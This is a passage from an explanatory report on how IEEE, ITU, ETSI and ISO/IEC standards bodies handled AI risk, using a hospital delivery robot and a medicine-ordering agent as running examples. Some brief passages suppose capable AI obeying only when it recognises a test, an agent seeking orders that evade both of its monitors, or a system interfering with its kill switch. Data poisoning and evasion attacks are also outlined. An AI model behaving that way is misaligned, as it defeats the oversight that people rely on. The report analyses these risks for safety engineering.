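P7006 was meant to give each person an AI agent that would negotiate with other machines over the use of that person's data, according to values the person had chosen. Its planners expected about 35 people to work on it. Its authorisation was due to run out at the end of 2021, and it is not on the IEEE's list of AI standards and projects as of January 2026. IEEE 7012 covers part of the same idea. Under it, a person picks a privacy agreement from a set of standard forms, a website or an AI agent can accept it, and both sides keep a record.

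The facial analysis project, P7013, ended more abruptly. In December 2019 the responsible committee discussed the project's scope, leadership and chances of progress, then dissolved the working group. Havens, the Initiative's executive director, proposed the motion and nobody objected, according to the minutes from IEEE (2019). The members still thought the work should go ahead. They planned to review the authorisation and build connections with developers of facial recognition, which suggests that the group had few. In 2023 the IEEE published a face recognition standard from a separate project. Its summary of the standard mentions function, performance and security, but not inclusion, which was in P7013's title.

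### IEEE 7000 and the tracing of values

IEEE 7000 is a process for identifying the human values a product affects and turning them into requirements that engineers can build and test. It applies to any product or service, with or without AI. At its launch, IEEE (2021) presented it as a way to combine ethical requirements with functional ones. Digital Watch's *IEEE launches standard addressing ethical concerns during system design* also emphasises turning values into system requirements, and arc42's *IEEE 7000-2021*, a reference page on software quality, describes values such as fairness and privacy as "first-class engineering requirements" under the standard.

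Suppose the supplier of the hospital's delivery robot decides to follow it. The team starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, where and how. The robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards and navigates by camera. On each trip it passes patients, visitors and cleaners, none of whom chose to buy it.

The team then asks these people what matters to them. Patients say they do not want a machine to film them in hospital gowns, and nurses say that medicine has to arrive on time. The team has to rank the two values it records, privacy and timely care, and it puts privacy first. The standard also covers ethical theories that can reveal values the interviews missed. For instance, a team might ask what would happen if every hospital in the country used the robot.

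"Privacy" is too vague for an engineer to test, so the team writes an ethical requirement that nobody should be able to identify a patient from anything the robot stores. The team then derives a system requirement from this: the software must blur every face before saving an image.

The team next looks for ways the design could fail the requirement. In trials, the software misses one face in 200. The robot records 2,000 faces a day, so it would store about ten recognisable ones. The team decides this is too many and replaces the camera with a sensor that measures distances and takes no pictures. The robot now moves more slowly through crowds, which makes care somewhat less timely, and the team records why it accepted this.

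If an engineer who has never met the patients proposes a camera two years later to speed the robot up, the engineer can use the record to trace the choice of sensor back through the blurring requirement to the value of privacy and the people who raised it. Without the record, the sensor might look like a previous team's odd choice, and somebody would probably replace it.

This is a sensible way to stop ethical decisions from getting lost in a long project, but it does not settle which decision is right. The standard requires a team to consider the values of the culture where it will deploy the system, so another supplier could rank timely care first, keep the camera and still have followed the process. According to the IEEE's introduction, reprinted in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the standard works best when top managers take responsibility for the product and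 allow enough time and money. Vlad, the engineer who commented on the second draft of the guidelines, had complained that managers often do neither.

A team could use the same process for very capable AI. It might name human control as a value and derive the requirement that a system stop within two seconds of an operator's command. A tester can check this on a delivery robot with a stopwatch. But a highly capable system might obey because it recognises that it is being tested, and timing its response would not reveal this. The process helps a team write the requirement, but evidence that a system meets it would have to come from the sort of research the 2016 committee wanted.

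ISO and the IEC then adopted IEEE 7000 under an agreement with the IEEE that lets them fast-track finished IEEE standards. National bodies approved the standard, which individual experts had voted on at the IEEE, in a ballot scheduled to run from 20 May to 7 October 2022. ISO/IEC/IEEE published the text that November as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, about fourteen months after it first came out.

The ISO/IEC subcommittee on software and systems engineering handled the adoption, rather than SC 42, the AI subcommittee. According to IEEE minutes, the IEEE committee that oversaw P7011 to P7014 had no liaison with SC 42 at the end of 2019, although both were working on AI.

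### IEEE 7009 and fail-safe design

The IEEE authorised work on a standard for fail-safe design in June 2017 and published it in July 2024, when general-purpose language models were already in wide use.

IEEE describes its fail-safe design standard as a technical baseline of methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. These mechanisms keep a fault from causing unacceptable harm, like the brakes on many trains that come on automatically when air pressure drops. Ken Wallace, who chaired the working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" (Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*). Designers using such a framework start with what a system must do when something goes wrong, then look for mechanisms that achieve it.

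*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), by Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues, described the project while it was under way. It covered failures caused by worn components, stresses from the surroundings, and a system's inadequate model of those surroundings. The delivery robot could fail because a wheel bearing wears out, somebody spills water in the corridor, or its map leaves out a new wall. In each case the designers need a way to detect the problem and a safe condition for the robot to reach. Stopping may be fine in a wide corridor but dangerous in front of a fire door, so the robot may need enough power and steering left to pull aside.

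Wallace's list of the published research that the working group drew on has 505 sources, including some for a follow-on standard. Of these, 365 are systematic reviews or similar syntheses. He warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. The search terms, which give a rough idea of the group's interests, include "anomaly", "harm", "tolerable" and "ALARP" (reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable"). None is specific to corrigibility, shutdown or reward. The group could have found work on those topics in other ways, but most of the terms are from functional safety.

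On paper, the standard could probably apply to an agent built on a language model, such as one that orders a hospital's medicines. The IEEE's summary does not limit the standard to machines that move, and software that places orders without a person approving each one is at least semi-autonomous. Some of the methods also carry over easily. For example, if the agent's orders exceed a daily limit, the hospital can cut off its access to the ordering system and have a pharmacist take over.

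Many of the failures would be harder to detect. A worn bearing makes a noise, but an agent that has misread a request may place a normal-looking order for the wrong drug. Engineers often add a second detector when the first is imperfect. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 serious mistakes a year and each of two monitors misses 1% of them. If the monitors miss mistakes independently, both will miss the same one about once in ten years. If they always miss the same mistakes, ten a year will get through.

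Functional safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure and try to avoid it by using different kinds of sensor. The same approach could help with an agent, although two monitors built on similar language models may well share blind spots. Unlike a bearing, a capable agent with a badly chosen goal might also look for orders that neither monitor would flag. A company could reasonably use IEEE 7009 for the limits and backup procedures around an agent, but it would need other evidence about how the agent itself behaves.

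The working group is now preparing a companion standard, P7009.1 (*Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*), which the IEEE authorised in November 2024. It covers how to intervene when a system in use starts behaving abnormally. Wallace lists "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident" among its search terms, which suggests that the group is borrowing from industries that investigate their accidents systematically. This approach is somewhat closer to the 2016 chapter, in which the committee wanted a special review whenever a system resisted correction.

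The chapter's review boards may also have a successor. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a list of authorised projects as of July 2026, includes P7999, on building ethics oversight into an organisation's AI projects. Two related projects cover the qualifications of people who do this work and the certification of organisations. The list does not mention the 2016 chapter, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

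### The certification programme

By the time the first edition appeared, the IEEE had also launched the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. As first designed, companies would seek certification for the processes behind their AI products and services, and a series of marks would show what they had achieved. The programme covered transparency, accountability and reducing algorithmic bias. Meeri Haataja chaired it, and the vice-chair was Ali Hessami, who also chaired the working group that wrote IEEE 7000.

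An auditor normally needs a standard before checking whether anyone meets it, but the IEEE did not publish its transparency standard until three years after the first edition, or its bias standard until almost six years after. The programme therefore set out to write its own specifications. This spared companies the wait for the slow working groups, but because the IEEE needed companies to apply, it also had a reason to keep the criteria easy to meet.

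Such a certificate could have helped the hospital. If the supplier's process for reducing bias had been certified, the hospital would have had some reason to expect that the supplier had tested the robot on a range of accents. The hospital would still have had to find out how well the robot understood the hospital's own patients. The programme's original subjects did not include safety, so the hospital would have learned little from a certificate about whether the robot could be stopped.

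### Global Initiative 2.0

In 2023 the executive committee agreed on a new version of the Initiative, Global Initiative 2.0. The IEEE page for the programme cites the spread of large language models and their use in critical infrastructure as reasons for it, and emphasises disinformation. The organisers planned to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and write toolkits for industries and governments. They also wanted to recruit a community of "AI Safety Champions" and make the IEEE 7000 series better known. The plan does not mention the omitted chapter.

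The organisers' main idea is a "safety first principle", under which developers would build safety in from the start instead of merely reducing risks. They intended to set it out in a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". On a second page about the programme, IEEE argues that reliability engineers have a well-established concept of safety, but that people often misunderstand or misuse it when they apply it to systems that involve both technology and society.

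The practical effect of this is unclear. A supplier that manages risk sells its medicine-ordering agent once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, whereas one that puts safety first would presumably have to show that the agent was safe before selling it. That could be a much stricter rule, but only if somebody decides how much evidence is enough, and the two pages do not specify who.

Engineers also define safety partly in terms of risk. In P7009.1, for instance, the IEEE working group aims to preserve "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". A developer who puts safety first therefore still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. The 2016 committee explained what it meant by "safe by design", but the relaunched programme uses almost the same phrase without defining it.

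In October 2026 the IEEE page still described the report as future work. The paragraph about it stops mid-sentence, after the words "challenges the risk-centric".

The IEEE has begun many projects on language models, including some on how to evaluate them and how to use them in schools and smart homes. It authorised P7018, on the security and trustworthiness of generative models, in June 2023 (IEEE, 2023). A project on the commercial use of AI agents followed in September 2025 (IEEE, *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The IEEE Computer Society's AI committee is responsible for both, so it is hard to tell how much the relaunch contributed. In 2026 the 7000 series itself gained a document on general-purpose AI, which IEEE lists as a recommended practice on the ethics of AI partners that imitate empathy.

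## What did the ITU and other telecommunications bodies do about AI risk?

The ITU held its first big meeting on AI, the AI for Good Global Summit, in Geneva in June 2017, six months after the IEEE released the first draft of its guidelines. About 500 people attended the three-day summit, which mostly discussed how AI could reduce hunger, disease and poverty. Over the next few years the ITU's technical groups worked on AI in phone networks, medicine and self-driving cars, while its member states argued about whether AI fell within the ITU's mandate. The European telecommunications body, ETSI, started later and treated AI as a computer security problem.

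### Why a telecommunications agency took up AI

The ITU allocates radio frequencies and helps write standards for video compression, so it was not an obvious host for a summit on AI. Its *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) justifies the role by arguing that AI needs huge amounts of data, that countries produce this data by going digital, and that they can't go digital without affordable internet access, which is the ITU's ordinary work. Houlin Zhao, the ITU's secretary-general, said in *AI for Good Global Summit 2018* (2018) that the agency was "well placed" to guide AI because it was already the UN's agency for information technology, and he offered it as a neutral platform.

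Its co-host was the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions. XPRIZE already had a $5 million contest, named after IBM's Watson system, for teams using AI on large social problems. In an article published by ITU, XPRIZE said it wanted more organisations to join the discussion.

Twenty other UN agencies were partners, and the organisers built the programme around the Sustainable Development Goals, the seventeen aims for 2030 that UN members had adopted in 2015. This was probably the easiest choice, because every government in the ITU had already agreed to the goals and none could complain that the agency was inventing a policy on AI. Safety was secondary to these goals. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017), the press release for the opening day, begins with poverty and health and adds that the event would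 look at safe and ethical AI "in parallel".

The focus on development affected which dangers people noticed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit that developing countries could gain from AI but ran the highest risk of being left behind. From a development perspective, the typical danger is that a country gets too little AI and gets it too late. Bostrom and the IEEE's committee on very capable AI had worried that a laboratory would build such AI before anyone knew how to control it.

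The summit was also unlike normal ITU business. According to the planning slides in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit*, governments supplied only 9% of the participants, while companies supplied 43%, UN agencies and charities 29%, and universities 13%. Participants did not have to negotiate a text, so speakers could say what they liked without committing anyone.

### Danger at the 2017 summit

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons, gave the clearest warning. He compared the makers of intelligent machines to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. Russell said that machines will become very good at doing what people ask, and that people have a long history of asking for the wrong thing. The IEEE committee had described the same problem as a mistake in an objective function,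 but Russell explained it in terms a diplomat could follow.

Other speakers worried about more immediate dangers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves already existed and that no multilateral standards covered military AI. Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, thought such weapons could annihilate humanity in minutes and so should meet a higher standard than human soldiers. Cindy Smith, who ran the UN's crime research institute, expected criminals to use whatever the industry built.

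The idea of a treaty came from Robert Kirkpatrick, the director of UN Global Pulse, a UN programme on big data. He mainly complained that data had come under the control of opaque and unregulated companies, but he added that existing agreements did not deal with AI, particularly "generalized AI". He foresaw international soft law, "potentially a Convention on AI", although a convention, unlike soft law, normally binds the states that ratify it.

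Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, doubted that any fixed set of rules would work, because AI changes so quickly that the rules would soon permit the wrong things and forbid the right ones. This is a good objection to detailed rules about particular systems, but a weaker one to duties such as reporting accidents, which can stay the same while the technology changes.

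Several of the scientists present also thought very capable AI was a long way off. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to develop deep learning, said the field was "very, very far" from human-level AI. He changed his mind in 2023 and became one of the best-known people to warn about it. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had worked in The Hague on the IEEE's chapter about very capable AI, also spoke in Geneva. The ITU's account includes his remarks on how machines that read text aloud could help illiterate people, and on how robots could share what they learn. The account has eleven pages on useful applications and two on "potential perils".

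The participants then split into sixteen working sessions. Those in the privacy session wanted model laws that countries could adopt. Those in the prosperity session proposed a non-profit that would match AI researchers with humanitarian projects and find money and data for them. Another group suggested an AI laboratory shared between countries, like CERN in particle physics. Most of the proposals concerned who would get access to data, tools and funding.

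Two sessions came closer to addressing AI safety. A group working on indicators of success wanted a way to assess the ethics of an AI system's effects before it was deployed. In the session on ethical development, Andy Chen of the IEEE Computer Society suggested monitoring what a system does, estimating the risk, and deciding what its "kill switch" would be. He did not explain how to keep a capable system from interfering with the switch, the problem Soares and his colleagues had failed to solve. The session closed with a recommendation that ethical guidelines give priority to AI's impact on developing countries.

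### The 2018 sessions on trust

The second summit, in May 2018, was meant to produce projects. ITU's *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018) lists fifteen proposals on health care, seven on cities, four on satellite images and nine on trust in AI.

Researchers who studied catastrophic risk helped to run the sessions on trust. According to CSER's *UN Conference* (2018), the team came from two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its leaders included the philosopher Huw Price, who had also worked on the IEEE chapter in The Hague, and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM.

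ITU's *Trust in AI* (2018) records that Price opened the day by distinguishing several kinds of trust. The machines must be trustworthy, and so must the developers who offer them to a community. Developers also need to trust one another across companies, countries and academic disciplines. Trust between developers matters a great deal if AI becomes dangerous, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to skip safety work will be tempted to skip its own. The projects were more modest. One was about mental health care, another was a public store of well-documented data, and another looked at how developing countries could stay stable as machines took over jobs.

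At ITU headquarters in 2018, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre, presented a project on getting policymakers and engineers to understand each other. An audience member asked why AI standards could not be the bridge between them. According to the live captions in ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018), she replied that she was not quite sure what "AI standards" meant. Her answer was fair, since hardly any AI standards existed at the time.

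Mark Jeffrey of Microsoft said that companies already followed management system standards for information security, which describe how to handle a breach and learn from it, so nobody has to rewrite the rules after every new attack. He said governments could recognise a similar international consensus instead of each inventing its own. Whittlestone liked the idea. Another member of the audience pointed out that the IEEE was already writing ethical standards for AI, but said that professional bodies did not want anyone to enforce them. This brief exchange covered most of the issues the standards bodies would argue about over the next five years.

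In *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* (2018), an attendee wrote that the right people had come but lacked shared concepts. The attendee found the discussion confused about the trade-off between doing good with AI and avoiding harm. For example, scanning crowds for likely criminals might reduce crime, but it is also mass surveillance.

### Phone networks and medicine

The summits wrote no standards. The ITU prepared for standards through focus groups, which are temporary groups open to non-members that study a subject before formal work begins. At the 2017 summit Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer known for his work on video compression, said that machine learning in communications was ready for standardisation. That November an ITU study group set up a focus group on the subject.

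The ITU's focus group on machine learning was active from January 2018 to July 2020 and drafted ten technical specifications, according to ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*. One of them became Recommendation Y.3172, a design for fitting machine learning into 5G and later networks. The study group put the text forward on 14 March 2019 and the ITU approved it on 22 June, according to ITU's *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019). Later Recommendations included one on grading a network's intelligence and one on handling data.

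Y.3172 describes a pipeline. Suppose an operator wants to save electricity by switching off some antennas at night. Its base stations report how many phones are connected, and software collects and cleans the reports. A model then predicts which antennas nobody will need. The model's advice passes through a policy stage, where the operator can set rules, such as never switching off the last antenna that covers a hospital, before instructions go out to the base stations. The operator can also train and test a model in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes don't affect real calls.

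These precautions are sensible and resemble the secure test environments and limits on action that the IEEE's committee had recommended for far more capable systems. The engineers arrived at them because an operator loses money and customers when its network fails. ITU's published contents list for Y.3172 has a chapter on security but none on safety.

The focus group on health began in July 2018, after participants at that year's summit had discussed a platform backed by the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO). Wiegand chaired the group. Its main idea was an independent test for medical AI. For each task, such as recognising skin cancer in photographs, experts would assemble test cases that no developer had seen and run every developer's model on them. Keeping the cases secret matters because a model trained on them can score well by memorising them and still fail on new patients.

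The group finished in 2023, and the ITU and the WHO replaced it with a permanent initiative that they run with the UN's intellectual property agency. The group's best-known results are guidance, such as the WHO's October 2023 advice to regulators, which covers topics such as documentation, data quality and testing. Regulators can draw on this advice, but it isn't a standard to which companies can be certified.

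### The Molly problem

The ITU's focus group on automated driving came closest to asking how an AI system can account for harm it has caused. It ran from January 2020 to September 2022 and had more than 350 participants, according to *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* by its chair, Balcombe (2023). The group sought international agreement on a minimum performance level for driving software, which should do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as the ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)* explains.

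Its members organised much of the work around a thought experiment. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses. The question is what should happen next. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents the case as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which philosophers ask whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit one person or another. Engineers rarely face the trolley problem, but somebody will eventually have to investigate a crash like Molly's, and the only evidence may be in the car.

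The group wanted to use that evidence to establish whether the software had correctly determined its location and speed, whether it had recognised the hazard, whether it had acted to avoid the hazard, and whether that action had worked. The order is useful because a failure at each step indicates a different fault.

Suppose the car was travelling at 36 kilometres an hour and could brake to a stop in 10 metres. Its record shows that the software detected an object 20 metres away, but recognised it as a person and braked only at 5 metres. The car would have hit Molly at about 25 kilometres an hour. If it had braked when it first detected the object, it would have stopped with 10 metres to spare. An investigator who knew only that the car "detected a pedestrian and braked" would miss the delay. Something similar happened in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Its software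 had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

The group also asked the public what a car should be able to recall. According to Balcombe, 99% of respondents expected it to recall the time and place of the collision, 96% whether it had detected Molly, and 91% whether it had detected her as a human. The results probably overstate how much people care, because the ITU invited anyone interested to answer online and respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. The survey also does little to show which data matter most, since nearly every answer was above 90%.

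ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report on the ethics and law of monitoring cars, describes a separate, more informative study by Balcombe and two colleagues. Most participants believed that self-driving cars would stop, record the scene and call the police after a crash, and apparently did not know that the law might not require this. They also said they would pay for these abilities, though less than their enthusiasm suggested. The researchers took this gap as a hint that the market alone would not provide what people wanted. It is weak evidence, since people often like things more than they want to pay for them. A better reason to expect the market to fail is that car buyers would be paying to protect other people, such as pedestrians.

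For the technical part of its work, the group proposed a common format for the evidence. Driving software tracks the position, speed and type of each object around the car. Every manufacturer's software would convert this data into the common format, using definitions from ETSI, and send it to a separate program that checks whether the car is driving safely. That program could run in the car or in a distant data centre, depending on what a regulator wanted.

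This approach has some difficulties. If the software never noticed Molly, the record will show a car driving properly along an empty road. The group recognised that a car must first be able to detect that it has hit someone, which may require separate impact sensors. Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to go from camera images to steering, so they may have no list of objects to convert. The group also acknowledged that manufacturers may not want to share the data.

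Balcombe's slides mark the hardest part, the measures of safety and the thresholds a car would have to meet, as future work. So the group had agreed on how to record what a car perceived, but not on how well it had to drive. This was still an advance on the IEEE's 2016 draft, in which another committee had only recommended something like a flight recorder.

The group's reports set no requirements, and a standard has been slow to follow. In October 2022 the group proposed turning the data format into a Recommendation, for which ITU set a target of December 2023. The target later slipped to 2025, and in summer 2025 ITU still listed the work as "under study". GlobalAutoRegs reports that an ITU expert presented the results to the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2023. That presentation may matter more than the proposed Recommendation, because the working party drafts vehicle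 regulations that bind the countries applying them.

### The dispute over the ITU's mandate

The ITU's founding treaty gives it responsibility for telecommunications, but its members disagree about how far that extends, a political question that all this work avoided. They had already argued bitterly about the internet at a 2012 conference in Dubai. There, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty and 55 did not, largely because the United States and its allies feared that the new text would give governments more control over the internet.

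The ITU's highest authority, the plenipotentiary conference, meets every four years and discussed AI at its 2018 meeting in Dubai. Groups of Arab and African states wanted a resolution that would give the agency a defined role in AI. The United States and others opposed this, and the conference ended without one. The AI for Good summits and the focus groups still continued, because the ITU could justify them as work on telecommunications or development.

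Supporters and opponents of ITU standards for AI both had a reasonable case. The ITU is one of the few places where a small country has the same vote as the United States or China, and it gives its Recommendations away free, whereas ISO sells its standards. A country with no AI industry has little influence over the private groups where engineers from large companies write their own rules. Opponents replied that AI is not telecommunications and that ISO and the IEC already had a committee for it. They also argued that governments have more power in the ITU than in other standards bodies, and worried about how some of them would use it.

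In December 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It added that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Human rights advocates objected that the proposals went beyond technical matters into how people would use the systems, and that almost nobody at the meetings represented the people the cameras would film.

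ITU Recommendations are voluntary, and any member state can object to a draft, but these safeguards are limited. A ministry with few engineers of its own may copy a Recommendation straight into a tender, and a state that sends no experts to a meeting is unlikely to object to anything there. A stronger reason for reassurance is that the number of proposals exaggerates Chinese influence. Some Chinese local governments reward companies for getting international standards approved, so a company may push for a standard that hardly anyone will use. Western companies could also have submitted proposals of their own. The episode shows how a body that approves uncontested texts quickly can end up adopting the views of whoever attends, but not that the ITU was unfit to work on AI.

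At the 2022 plenipotentiary in Bucharest, states that wanted a larger role for the ITU in AI reached a compromise with those that opposed it. Resolution 214, the first on AI adopted by a plenipotentiary, supported the AI for Good programme and the ITU's other work on AI, but only as it relates to telecommunications and within the agency's existing mandate. The ITU's standardisation assembly set a similar limit in New Delhi in October 2024, when it adopted its own first resolution on AI, which covered only AI "in support of" telecommunications and information technology. The next chance for states to revise Resolution 214 was the plenipotentiary in Doha in November 2026.

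Although it has not won the argument, the ITU has meanwhile broadened its work on AI by sharing the subject with ISO and the IEC. The three organisations launched a common database of AI standards at the 2025 AI for Good summit. That December they held an AI standards summit in Seoul, where they promised to pay more attention to human rights and to AI's social effects. The arrangement reduces duplication and lets each organisation keep its own committees, but it does not oblige any of them to take up a risk that the others have left out.

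### ETSI and attacks on AI

In October 2019 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which companies can join directly, created a group on securing AI. The group's founders included BT, Telefónica, Huawei and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They planned to protect AI systems from attack, defend other systems against attackers who use AI, and use AI to defend against attacks.

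Its problem statement, published in December 2020, describes what an attacker could do at each stage of a machine-learning system's life. While the supplier is training the hospital's delivery robot, for example, someone could slip mislabelled pictures into the data so that the robot learns to ignore a certain kind of obstacle, which is called poisoning. Once the robot is at work, someone could stick a pattern on a door so that the robot's software classifies it as a clear corridor, which is called evasion. Someone could also send the software thousands of inputs and use the outputs to copy the model or work out whose data it was trained on. The group also discussed bias, ethics and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, but only as side issues.

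Treating AI risk as a security problem had practical advantages. Telecommunications companies already employed people who understood attackers, and customers already paid for protection from attacks. People could also want protection against poisoned data without agreeing about superintelligence or which values a robot should respect.

ETSI turned this work into requirements in April 2025, when it published a technical specification on baseline security for AI models and systems. It based the specification on a British government code of practice from that January. In January 2026 ETSI released a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's thirteen principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers and operators have to assess threats, protect their data and models, test before release, monitor the system in use, and securely delete data and models when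 they retire it.

Some of these requirements would help even if nobody attacked the system. One is that an AI system connected to other systems should have only the permissions it needs. If the hospital's medicine-ordering agent can only order from the approved list, it can't empty the hospital's bank account, whether a criminal has taken it over or it has misinterpreted its instructions. Monitoring the agent's behaviour also helps in both cases.

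The standard is weaker against risks that come from the system itself. A security engineer normally assumes that the software's makers know what they want it to do and that an outsider is trying to make it do something else. But if training has given an agent a goal that its makers did not intend, protecting the model from intruders will not correct that goal. The standard also covers only systems that a developer means to deploy, not those that academics build only for research. That exclusion is sensible for a student's experiment, but basic research was also where Cihon had expected standards to have the least influence.

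## How did ISO and IEC turn AI risk into trustworthiness and risk management?

ISO and the IEC created their AI subcommittee, SC 42, in October 2017, ten months after the IEEE released its first draft guidelines. SC 42 grouped AI risks under the broad term "trustworthiness" and used ISO's existing method for managing risks of any kind. Its two main documents, both from 2023, describe how an organisation should examine the risks of its AI systems, but the organisation decides how much risk to accept.

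### Vladivostok and Beijing

The joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, JTC 1, held its 2017 annual meeting in Vladivostok. According to its press release, AI came up throughout the meeting, and the delegates voted unanimously to create a new subcommittee. The release listed likely topics, starting with terminology and ending with risk mitigation.

The joint committee justified its founding proposal, which IEC (2017) circulated for approval, by saying that more products were using AI effectively, regulators were taking an interest, and new regulation was possible. It said standards would help people communicate about AI, win acceptance for concepts that support AI's development, and address the concerns of governments and society. The committee thought standards would be necessary for "widespread acceptance and use of AI in global society".

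This aim is reasonable, since people have little reason to rely on a product that nobody can vouch for. But it frames risk mainly as an obstacle to adoption, whereas the IEEE's committee on very capable AI had wanted developers to change how they built their systems.

The joint committee also wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody was developing anything that would overlap with SC 42's work. By then the IEEE had authorised at least six standards projects on AI ethics. The committee listed the IEEE on the same form as an organisation to work with, so it at least knew that the IEEE was relevant.

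JTC 1 recommended four topics: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees its committees, excluded societal concerns. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), delegates at SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, replied that "societal concerns" was a very broad term that covered some things within JTC 1's remit and some outside it. They asked the board to lift the exclusion, and it agreed that May. Without that decision, SC 42 would have had little authority to write its later report on ethics.

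The United States, through ANSI, won the secretariat, which manages the committee's work. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) cites people familiar with the process who said that countries had competed hard for it. Ding, Triolo and Sacks saw the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Wael Diab as chair, as a consolation of sorts for China. Diab was a senior director at Huawei, although JTC 1 lists him under the American national body. He is due to remain chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

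China sent a large delegation to the Beijing meeting, with members from Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime, and presented a white paper on AI standards that more than 30 organisations had contributed to. A Chinese official took charge of the study group on computational methods. Ding and colleagues thought that this strong start and SC 42's wide scope could let Chinese organisations influence ethical as well as technical norms. They worried that government-steered organisations would reduce the influence of independent civil society.

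The list of posts suggests that China's influence was more limited. The convener of the trustworthiness group came from Ireland, and the editors of its early documents came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. China kept the group on computational methods and supplied the editor of that group's first report. Any country can comment and vote on a draft, so these posts don't show who shaped a text, but they give no sign that China took over the ethical work.

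### Surveys first, guidance later

SC 42 began with one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups. By April 2019 it had five working groups, covering foundations, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI, and computational methods. The trustworthiness group started with technical reports and left requirements for later, which was sensible because the committee could hardly agree on requirements for things it had not yet defined. Until April 2019 the foundations group had five different working definitions of artificial intelligence.

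The table lists the main documents on risk. The third column gives the date when SC 42 approved the project or agreed to put it to a ballot, whichever is available.

| Document | Subject | Project approved or sent to ballot | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | October 2018 | May 2020 |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | October 2018 | March 2021 |
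| TR 24027 | Bias | October 2018 | November 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and vocabulary | 2018 | July 2022 |
| TR 24368 | Ethical and societal concerns | April 2019 | August 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | October 2018 | February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | October 2020 | December 2023 |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety | April 2020 | January 2024 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability | May 2021 | April 2024 |

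The report on neural networks covers robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change. A tester can measure how often a network fails on a large set of altered inputs, try the network in the field, or sometimes prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter its answer. SC 42 had planned to publish this report in August 2019 but took about a year and a half longer. The report on bias describes how unfairness enters a system through people, data and engineering choices, and how to measure it. The report on ethics surveys principles such as accountability, fairness and human control of technology.

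### What trustworthiness means

The first report in the series, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations that a system affects, or that affect it. Suppose a hospital expects its delivery robot to bring 95% of medicines on time, and patients expect it not to film them. The robot is trustworthy in these respects if it meets both expectations and somebody can check that it does.

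The second half of the definition is useful because a supplier can't satisfy it with reputation or good intentions alone. The first half depends on people having the right expectations. If nobody at the hospital has thought about what the robot might do in a fire, there will be no expectation to verify. The report also leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, so a buyer can't use it to find out how reliable a system needs to be.

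Safety is one of a dozen examples of what trustworthiness can include, along with security, privacy, transparency, quality and usability. This breadth made the word attractive to a committee, because a security expert, a consumer advocate and a manufacturer could all support trustworthiness and each work on the part they cared about. But the definition does not rank these qualities, so somebody else has to choose when making a robot more transparent would make it less private, or making it more usable would make it less safe.

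ISO/IEC recommended risk management as a way to build trustworthy systems, and considered it especially suited to new technologies, "where the unknown is greater than the known". Regularly looking for problems is more useful when a technology is new. But risk management normally also includes estimating how likely each problem is, and those estimates are least reliable when nobody has much experience with the technology.

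The report mentions an alternative for such cases, the precautionary principle, which holds that people facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm should not delay effective measures just because the science is uncertain. ISO/IEC suggested it as one technique safety engineers can use where applicable, and described risk management at much greater length.

### General AI, control and mistaken goals

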